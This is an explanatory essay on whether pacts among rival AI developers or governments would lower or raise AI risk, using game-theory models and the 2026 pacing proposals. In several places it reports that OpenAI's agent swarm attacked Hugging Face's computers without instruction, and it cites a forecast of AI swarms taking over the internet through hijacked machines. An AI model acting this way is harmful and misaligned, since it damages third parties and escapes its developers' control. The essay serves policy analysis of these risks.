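# Would a cooperative pact among rival AI developers or governments reduce or increase the danger from advanced AI?

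## What a pact between AI rivals would consist of

A few companies build frontier AI, the most capable general AI systems at a given date. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, all American-owned. China has its own laboratories. The companies compete for customers, researchers and investors. Their governments compete too, because many officials expect the country that leads in AI to gain a lasting economic and military advantage. President Trump has said "Whoever wins AI, wins", according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*.

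Since at least 2023, people worried about competition in AI have proposed that rival companies and states agree to restrain it. Such a pact would bind them to share safety work, follow common rules or limit AI development. Supporters think it would relieve the pressure to cut corners. Critics reply that careful developers would lose the lead to careless ones, that the public would trust empty promises, or that the few firms and governments inside the pact would gain too much power. Much of this disagreement depends on what the pact contains, and people arguing about "cooperation" often have quite different agreements in mind.

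The main rival states are the United States and China, but their partners matter too. In an essay on where the two countries might stand in 2028, Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI) and credits American and allied innovation and US export controls. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, since export controls handicap its Chinese competitors. Countries without frontier AI companies also have some leverage. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr under which India, Japan, Brazil, the EU states and others would open their combined markets only to AI companies that accept pre-release testing and independent audits.

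These rivals have four dangers in common. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot stop or reverse. The second is misuse, in which a person or group uses a working system to cause mass harm. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) reports that Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears above all that a chatbot could walk an amateur through making a biological weapon. The third is war over AI, which could start if one state expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage and attacked while it still could. The fourth is extreme concentration of power, in which a company, a government or a small group controls systems so capable that nobody else can hold it to account. A loss of control in one company's data centre may injure everyone, including its competitors, while concentrated power endangers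 everyone except, perhaps, whoever ends up with it.

Competition aggravates these dangers through racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible, whatever the state of safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) explains that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. A developer that expects the winner to gain a decisive advantage therefore has a motive to cut corners even if it would rather not. The same paper cites Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare the situation to the Cold War and suggest that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

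### Five kinds of pact

Pacts differ in depth, that is, in how much a member gives up and how hard it would be to take back.

The shallowest pact is an exchange of information, in which members report accidents and near misses to one another and share research on making AI systems safe. A company gives up some privacy about failures that its customers, regulators or opponents in court may want to know about. It may also give up part of its commercial edge, because techniques that make a model follow instructions more reliably tend to make it more useful. The leader's methods then spread to those behind it, a process known as diffusion. But nobody has to slow down, and a member who regrets joining can stop reporting. One example is the incident hotline with China that the White House has taken steps to set up, and that Amodei (2026) applauds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

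Common standards with outside inspection go further. Members agree, for example, on how to contain a model during training or which tests it must pass before release, and they let outsiders check compliance. Each member gives up the final say on whether its own product is safe and opens its training methods and incident records to people it does not control. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that even developers who try to act responsibly are likely to disagree about what is safe, so agreeing on a standard may be hard. Some member will probably sign a standard it considers too lax or needlessly strict.

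Members of a pact could agree to pacing, which means holding the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match, without necessarily stopping. One form is a capability threshold, under which a model that can do a certain dangerous thing goes no further until certain safeguards are in place. Another is a compute budget, which caps the resources used for training. The leader gives up revenue and perhaps part of its lead, while a company further back gives up its best chance of overtaking. Aditya Sinha, in The New Indian Express, objects that a system of certified checkpoints freezes the companies' ranking at the moment they adopt it. That would depend on the terms, since a ceiling that binds only the largest training runs would let companies with smaller runs catch up.

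In a verified halt, members stop training more capable systems and accept whatever inspection the others need to verify that they have stopped. They could keep running their existing models, but they would forgo better ones while the halt lasted and give up the secrecy of their data centres. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit organisation, have drafted a treaty for a halt between states.

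The deepest pact is a single joint project. Members pool their researchers, compute and models in one organisation, somewhat as European states pooled their particle physics at CERN, and stop building frontier systems separately. They give up their independence, since a member that later wants to leave no longer has a team or a current model of its own. The project would end the race between members, but it could still run at full speed if they feared an outsider. Someone who mainly wants time for safety research might well prefer a halt. Because the project would leave only one developer among the members, someone who mainly worries about concentrated power might prefer almost any other arrangement.

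### The proposals of 2026

Two documents from the summer and autumn of 2026 set the terms of the current discussion. The earlier is "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement by employees of the leading AI companies, dated 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 a day later in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Fortune (2026) lists senior signatories including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the statement as companies.

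The statement starts from the companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict exactly how this would affect the speed of progress. It asks Washington to support international work on methods and institutions to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted by The Next Web. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the reasoning is that no single company or country can slow things down alone. The statement doesn't call for a stop or a pause, so a person could sign it believing that a way to slow development should exist but shouldn't be used yet. The signatories want the tools needed for two of the five kinds of pact, a limit on pace and a halt, but have committed to neither.

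In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called on AI companies to coordinate. They described coordinated pacing as probably the only mechanism that could prevent a catastrophe.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) appeared eight days later and gives two reasons for Amodei's change of mind. First, AI has begun to contribute heavily to building the next generation of AI. He calls this recursive self-improvement, and it could outrun people's ability to understand the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone telling them to. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked machines, though this is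 his personal forecast.

He also addresses the objection that nobody would have a good use for the extra time. He thought this was true in 2023, when an open letter called for a pause, because models were then too weak to display the faults that researchers needed to study. Current models do display them, so he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend). Under his version of pacing, training continues, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard each model, and third parties confirm that they have done so.

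The plan has three steps, which he says need not come strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives a team from an outside body, such as the research organisation METR, lasting access much like an employee's. The team verifies that the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and helps to assess training processes as well as finished models.
2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
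3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's, so far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately and unilaterally. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), the commitment includes desks in the office, badges, company laptops, direct access to staff, and freedom to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic may remove sensitive information, but not a finding for being unfavourable. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison is imperfect because a bank examiner works for the supervisor, whereas Anthropic invites and contracts its own evaluators, as Sinha observes in The New Indian Express.

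Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree on how fast they will improve their products, so the American companies would need an antitrust waiver from the government to coordinate. Amodei would prefer regulation of every US frontier company, since that would also cover those that refuse to cooperate, according to a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that, because legislation is slow, he wants the companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime.

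Amodei sketches four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The level below the pause is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which he considers barely possible. He likens it to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their nuclear missiles. He also argues that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. Shultz (2026) quotes and attacks this passage in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. To preserve that lead, Amodei would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from China and tighten security at the American companies. How much the democracies could slow down would therefore depend on China's progress, and they would have to bargain with China over safety while working to keep it behind.

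The three steps differ in whom they bind. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) notes that the evaluators bind the company that makes the promise, and that the promise is credible because the company gives up money, confidentiality and managerial freedom. Coordination at home and abroad serves to bind competitors. This distinction seems right, and it explains why a sceptic can admire the embedded evaluators and still suspect the rest of the plan. But trying to bind competitors is hardly proof of bad faith, since a company that limited only its own pace would do little to control the pace of frontier development.

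In November Amodei turned to legislation, and he now proposes a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and some means of pacing the frontier. He calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. That seems somewhat inconsistent with the full pause at the top of his own four levels, and with Anthropic's appeal in June for a global agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, covered in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). His plan does not include a joint project.

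### Two games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of whether rivals who signed such a pact would have any reason to keep it. In both, two developers each decide whether to restrain themselves or race, and the numbers represent how good the outcome is for the developer making the choice.

| | Prisoner's dilemma: rival restrains | Prisoner's dilemma: rival races | Assurance game: rival restrains | Assurance game: rival races |
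|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player restrains | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Player races | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Suppose two AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma in which each can race or restrain itself. If the rival restrains itself, racing yields 4 points and restraint 3. If the rival races, racing yields 1 and restraint 0. Racing is better by one point whatever the rival does, so both race and receive 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. Trust doesn't solve this, because a player certain that its rival will keep the pact still gains a point by breaking it. Enforcement would help because a penalty of more than one point for racing makes restraint the better choice in both cases. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, open or secret, the penalty must exceed two points to have the same average effect.

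The assurance game differs from the previous game only in that a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. The best reply to restraint is now restraint, which yields 3 rather than 2, and the best reply to racing is still racing, which yields 1 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable outcomes. If a player believes that its rival will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* exceeds one half. Each side therefore needs only enough confidence in the other, which inspection can supply even if nobody has the power to punish. Such a pact is a self-enforcing agreement, meaning that each member prefers to keep it given what the others would do if it did not.

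Much therefore depends on whether the lone racer gets 4 or 2, that is, on whether winning the race is beneficial or dangerous. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the prisoner's dilemma to the companies, none of which can slow down alone without losing out. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects that model for a race between states to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, because such a race is too dangerous even for the winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses the same payoff structure as *The Manhattan Trap*, with 5 points each for mutual restraint, 3 for a lone racer and 0 for the player left behind. These figures express a judgement about risk but are not evidence for it. Someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely will give the lone racer a higher payoff, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma again.

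*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) shows that the value of a pact depends on the size of the risk. In each round of its game, two unsafe players earn 2 points each and two safe players earn only 1 each, so they would gain nothing from a pact if there were no risk of disaster. Over the whole race, two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each, while two who never do can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety therefore gives the higher expected score once the risk of disaster from never choosing safety exceeds about 13% (1 − 59/68). Even then, the unsafe choice remains more tempting in every round.

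Real rivals may also differ in ways that a symmetrical table doesn't show. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) varies the gap in capability between two states and the risk of catastrophe. Depending on these two factors, both states pause, both race, or both would pause if they could trust each other. In the remaining case, the leader finds it rational to pause but the laggard still prefers to race, so the prospects for a treaty are poor even if the leader wants one.

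### A break-even calculation

Even members who mean to keep a pact may fail to, and a failed pact could leave the world worse off than no pact. Suppose, using numbers invented for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 30% in a race, 10% under a pact that holds and 45% under a pact that collapses. If the pact holds with probability *h*, the overall risk after signing is 10*h* + 45(1 − *h*) per cent. This is below 30% only when *h* is greater than 15/35, or about 43%. A pact with a 50% chance of holding would lower the risk to 27.5%, while one with a 25% chance would raise it to just over 36%.

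Each figure is open to dispute. The 30% depends on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and how closely the rivals are matched. Someone who puts it at 15% should want the pact only if it is at least 86% likely to hold. The 10% depends on how well members use the time and what outsiders do meanwhile. It also covers all four dangers combined, so anyone who expects a successful pact to lead to tyranny will put it higher.

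The critics' case depends mostly on the 45% risk after a collapse. Collapse could be worse than an ordinary race if one member had advanced in secret while the others slowed down, or if everyone then rushed to catch up using the compute they had accumulated. Detecting secret work early would reduce the danger. If the risk after a collapse were 35%, the pact would need only a 20% chance of holding to be worthwhile, and if collapse merely restored the original race, any chance of holding would be enough.

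The chance that the pact holds, *h*, should rise with better verification and stiffer penalties, and should be a good deal higher if the rivals are in an assurance game. It probably falls the longer the pact has to last. The depth of the pact affects several of the figures at once. A shallow pact, such as an exchange of incident reports, might lower the risk only from 30% to 28% if it held and raise it to 31% if it broke down. It would then need a better than one-in-three chance of holding to reduce the expected risk, and the reduction would be two percentage points at most.

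## The case that a pact would reduce the danger

Supporters of a pact need to show that a race is much more dangerous than mutual restraint, as in the invented figures above (30% against 10%). They argue first that a developer that moves faster keeps most of the benefit, in customers, investment and prestige, while a disaster caused by its haste would harm everyone. Economists call harm to people outside a decision a negative externality.

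Suppose five companies are each worth 100. A shortcut in testing would win one of them 3 at its competitors' expense, but would add one percentage point to the chance of a disaster that ruins all five. The added risk costs that company only 1 on average, so it takes the shortcut. When all five do the same, the gains cancel out, the risk rises by about five points, and each company is about 5 worse off than if none had taken it. This can happen without any company being reckless or misjudging the odds, and even these calculations leave out the public's losses.

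Drug companies also profit from reaching the market first, yet they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, attribute this to customers, courts and regulators, who make unsafe products expensive for their makers. They expected these pressures to work less well on AI because customers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm would reach people who never bought it, and a large enough disaster would cost more than a company or its insurer could pay. They also concede that late entrants sometimes do better than pioneers. If being first brings little advantage in AI, developers have little reason to cut corners to get there.

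*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) illustrates the argument with numbers. Three companies race from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and a disaster at any one of them destroys the value of all three. When each company considers only its own share of that loss, they finish in 18 months. A common rule setting one research speed to maximise their joint value would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Delay helps because safety researchers keep learning, which reduces the remaining danger by about 8% with each extra month and almost two thirds with each extra year.

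Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from a forecast. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the companies reach the finish. If the danger came only from running AI systems month after month, and did not rise with their abilities, delay would do harm by adding months of exposure.

The argument therefore depends on safety researchers using the time well. *Against racing to AGI* uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's picture, in which safety research widens the range of capabilities that people can handle and other research pushes the frontier towards the edge of that range. A race moves people and AI labour from safety research to pushing the frontier. It may also take capabilities beyond the point where some safety methods work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that a race would make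 it much harder for the US and Chinese governments to work together on safety research. It would probably also encourage secrecy and so hamper public debate about the risks.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) gives the best-known formal version of the argument. In its model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a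 rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without letting the follower overtake. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by dropping its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *D* to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore overtakes if

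*s* − *D* > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > *D*/*e*.

So the leader chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity, its safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 40%. The follower would then get 0.3 whether it overtook (0.6 − 0.3) or stayed behind (0.6 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. Two teams that are exactly level take no precautions, however mild their enmity. This is hard to believe of real companies, and it follows from the assumption that the higher score always wins.

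A pact to share the prize can lower *e*. Suppose *e* is 1 and the teams agree beforehand that the winner will hand over a third of its gains. Success is now worth two thirds to the winner and one third to the loser, so a rival's success is half as good as one's own. This lowers *e* to 0.5 and the risk of disaster from 70% to 40%. The leader benefits too, since a 60% chance of two thirds of the prize is worth 0.4, while a 30% chance of the whole prize was worth only 0.3. The leader would do best to promise about 41% of its gains, because *e* would then equal its lead of 0.3 and it could choose complete safety.

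If the winner of the race gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, nobody will be able to enforce its promise to compensate the losers. Armstrong and colleagues suggest less direct ways to reduce enmity, such as building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging into joint projects. Compensation could also come before the race ends. *The IAEA Solution* describes a self-enforcing agreement in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return.

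Gan's figures also suggest that the prize causes much of the haste. Removing the contest for it, while each company still bears only its own share of the risk, eliminates over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on whether it is removed before or after that limited exposure to the risk. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

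There is some evidence that people behave like the teams in these models. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) sets out the rules of the two-player game described earlier. A safe round moves a player forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5, the race lasts nine rounds on average, and the player further ahead at the end wins 100 points. Unsafe rounds raise the chance of losing everything, including the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also adjusted to their opponent's earlier choices. A game played for points is weak evidence about executives or generals, but it suggests that a pact will have the most trouble restraining whoever is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, gives a more hopeful result for moderate hostility, under which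 the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### The dispute over information

Almost every proposed pact has members tell each other more about their work. Armstrong and colleagues found that sharing this information can raise the risk, which is a problem for supporters of a pact.

Their simplest case has *n* teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with capabilities anywhere between 0 and μ. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But it also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety. With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would both choose complete safety, while four teams would each choose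 a safety level of 0.5, which is one reason to favour a merger.

The probability of disaster is zero when the two teams know nothing about either's capability, 33% when each knows only its own, and 42% when each also knows its rival's. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, but a weak team seldom wins unless its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are known, the winner takes risks whenever the contest is close, even if both teams are strong. When enmity is low, the risk can be higher if each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, it is 78% in that case and 67% when both capabilities are public.

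Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model, so a lead in performance makes victory more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time if *m* is 1, 82% if it is 5 and 95% if it is 10. In their main simulation, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. Below that, public information is safer because some teams learn that they are too far behind to gain enough from cutting corners.

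Two Cold War cases illustrate both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to catch up. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' 4. Better information might have prevented that rush. The launch of Sputnik, however, showed Americans that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and the US government made its own delayed satellite programme a priority. The cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen as examples.

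Frontier AI may now be in the range where openness is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when developers know how to turn effort into progress, and the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. But both models assume that rivals have no agreement and can respond to news only by taking more or less care. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which lets firms hide their internal capabilities, finds that secrecy becomes a problem of its own once rivals are trying to restrain themselves. News that a competitor is three months behind could reassure both sides if they have agreed to limits, but could start a sprint if they haven't. Exchanging information about capabilities is therefore a poor first step unless limits follow soon after. Sharing accident reports is less risky because they need not reveal who is ahead.

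Publishing research is different from disclosing one's position in the race. In Gan's model, companies that immediately published every capability finding would slow to the pace they would set if they coordinated, because none could get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues ask what would make a company choose restraint when it cannot be sure of its rival. Let *a* be its payoff if both develop responsibly, *b* if it does so alone, *c* if only the rival does, and *d* if neither does. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability *p*, it should cooperate when

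*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things therefore favor cooperation: more trust (a higher *p*), a larger shared upside (a higher *a*), less exposure to betrayal (a higher *b*), a smaller advantage from betraying (a lower *c*) and a larger shared downside (a lower *d*). In the assurance game above, with payoffs of 3, 0, 2 and 1, a company needed to put *p* above one half to justify cooperating. If it could limit its losses from betrayal so that *b* rose from 0 to 0.5, *p* would only have to exceed one third.

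Trust among the American companies has probably grown during 2026. Fudenberg and Koh record that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported Amodei's call for pacing. Then, on 29 September, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address speed. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body, which is backed by a government regulator that can impose sanctions, with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no such backing. The nuclear body is generally thought to have done better. By that standard the accord is a weak basis for trust. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators before anyone else had to is better evidence, because the company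 gives something up by doing so.

Rivals would all benefit greatly from a pact that gave researchers an extra year or two if, as Amodei now thinks, researchers could use that time well. Companies would also give up less than it might seem, because, as Askell and colleagues stress, they can agree on a minimum level of care and still compete on everything else.

A company that slows down alone falls behind and gains little safety. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the coordinated research share, its rivals slow down only partway, and the industry gets only part of the risk reduction that a rule for everyone would bring. The members of a pact would face the same problem with outsiders.

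Breaking a pact also brings a large advantage, and AI's growing role in AI research may be increasing it. In Gan's 18-month race, the companies need about 15 months to get halfway up the scale of capability and only 3 to cover the rest. A company that secretly kept going while the others held back near the end could pull far ahead in about three months.

That leaves the shared downside, the loss everyone would suffer in a disaster. Warnings from the companies' own staff, and the attack on Hugging Face, have made a disaster easier to imagine than it was in 2019. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that fear of a disaster will not slow a race. If the rival is going to race anyway, a company faces the catastrophe whether or not it joins in, so the loss lowers *b* and *d* by the same amount and cancels out of the comparison. A supporter of pacts can accept this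 argument, since it implies that fear cannot replace an agreement. But the loss cancels exactly only if a second racer adds no danger. Where each company's systems might fail separately, as in Gan's model, joining the race makes a disaster more likely, and the shared downside gives a company some reason to hold back.

Exposure and advantage look the worst of the five conditions in 2026. Inspection and penalties could also change these two the most, which favours a binding pact over more non-binding promises.

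### Pooling safety research

Rivals could also reduce the risk by doing more safety research, but each has too little reason to pay for work that protects the others. Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, and each side takes less care because its rival receives part of the benefit. This model seems closer to the present industry, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though OpenAI had not won any race.

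In a hypothetical group of five companies, each unit that one company spends on shared safety research returns 0.4 units to every company, including the one that spent it. The table gives each company's net gain when some of them contribute one unit each.

| Number contributing | Net gain of a contributor | Net gain of a company that does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
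| 3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.0 | – |

No company would pay alone, because it would spend 1 to get back 0.4. If all five pay, each spends 1 and gets back 2, but any one of them could raise its gain from 1 to 1.6 by withdrawing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty of more than 0.6 for failing to pay would remove the incentive to withdraw. The pool could start without all five, since three contributors would already come out ahead. Members could also deny the results to companies that don't pay. Unlike in an ordinary research club, however, this would put the members themselves at risk, because a company without the results is more likely to cause the disaster they fear.

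Pooling may reduce the danger much less than pacing. In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25% reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, compared with about 4% under the common rule on speed. The difference depends on the model's assumption of diminishing returns, in which quadrupling safety compute makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. Pooling would look better if a larger safety effort achieved more than the model assumes.

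*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines how much rival states could safely share. It judges four areas of work against four risks: joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

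Rivals can cooperate fairly safely on verification research. It aims to confirm claims developers have already made, such as how much compute a training run used, so it need not make anyone's AI more capable. Inspectors might still learn about a data centre's hardware and security, and a partner might build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

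Shared protocols are also good candidates for cooperation, because they consist mostly of what all sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident, which dangerous abilities should trigger safeguards, or how to secure model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The main hazard is that governments and companies often try to steer international standards to their own advantage.

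Sharing infrastructure is harder, because a member could use a computing cluster meant for large safety experiments to build something harmful. The risk of sharing an evaluation depends on what it tests. Rivals can compare tests for false or biased answers without revealing much, but a test of a model's skill at cyberattacks may reveal what the tester knows about such attacks. Techniques for drawing out a model's best performance can also improve the model itself. For example, telling models to "think step by step" produced much better results on many tasks, and some developers have since built step-by-step reasoning into their models.

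Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation and leave its benefits for later work, so their ranking does not show where joint effort would prevent the most harm. Verification and protocols would help rivals write and police a pact, but they would not by themselves make an AI system do what its developers intend. Research on how to do that is harder to share because it can make models more useful as well as safer. American companies might pool some of it among themselves, but they would have to exchange a narrower range of it with Chinese laboratories.

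Rivals can share some safety work without a pact, because the giver gains more than it loses. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Bucknall and colleagues think that a state could likewise give away a reliable way to stop AI systems from copying and improving themselves without human approval, as long as the method revealed nothing sensitive.

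## The case that a pact would increase the danger

Members of a pacing pact would have to slow down, whereas the United States could give away its designs for nuclear locks without slowing any of its own weapons programmes. Critics expect less careful developers to use the time that members lose to advance their own work. A critic can believe this and still accept that racing is dangerous. The dispute is then over two parts of the break-even calculation above, namely how likely a pact is to hold and how bad things would be if it didn't.

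### Who joins and who stays out

A voluntary pact attracts the developers who most fear what they are building, since a developer who thinks the danger is slight sees only drawbacks in joining. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity while working at Anthropic, Carlsmith (2026) points out that such a developer will race whatever the others do. It wouldn't want a general slowdown even if everyone else agreed to one. Neither of the two games described earlier fits this developer, because in both each player prefers mutual restraint to mutual racing.

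Suppose that five developers are equally likely to reach advanced AI first. Three are careful and would cause a disaster 10% of the time, while two are careless and would cause one 40% of the time. The overall risk is 22%. Now the careful three form a pact to slow down and use the extra time to halve their risk to 5%, but their combined chance of finishing first drops from 60% to 20%. The overall risk rises to 33%, even though every member has become safer. The pact lowers the risk only if its members' chance of finishing first stays above about 51%, which is an argument for Amodei's rule that American companies should slow down by no more than their lead.

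The careless developer may even be inside a member state. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause could drive work underground, or that a national security exemption could move it from civilian companies to the military. He expects military developers to focus more on destructive uses and face less public oversight, and thinks they might be worse at alignment.

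Developers who agree about the danger may still prefer to stay out of a pact and leave the burden to others. Barrett (1994) studied this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, which models treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One model jointly determines how many countries sign, what they agree to and how the rest respond. In the other, countries deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a defector, but only in ways they wouldn't later prefer to call off. In both models, when many countries share the environmental resource, treaties achieve little more than the countries would do without them.

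A simple example of the kind common in this literature shows why. Each unit of restraint by one developer benefits every other developer by 1, and a developer that restrains itself by *x* units loses *x*²/2. If *m* developers form a pact and choose the level of restraint best for the group, each restrains itself by *m* − 1 units.

| Members | Payoff to a member that stays | Payoff to a member that leaves |
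|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 8 | 12 |
| 10 | 40.5 | 72 |

In a pact of four, each member restrains itself by 3 units. It loses 4.5 from its own restraint and gains 9 from the restraint of the other three, for a net gain of 4.5. If it leaves, the remaining three cut their restraint to 2 units each, so the leaver gains 6 and loses nothing. Members of larger pacts must restrain themselves more, so they avoid a larger loss by leaving, and no pact with more than three members is stable.

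Real treaties often have far more than two or three members. Harstad, in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, puts the average environmental agreement at 25 countries. But a treaty with many members may require little of them. In the first period of the Kyoto Protocol, 35 countries promised to cut emissions by an average of 5%. The theory is also less secure than it looks. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) observes that economists had based their consensus about small coalitions on examples with particular formulas. A limit of two or three members would matter less in AI than in climate policy as long as most frontier developers are in the United States and China. It would matter more for a pact among companies, or if many more countries learned to build frontier systems.

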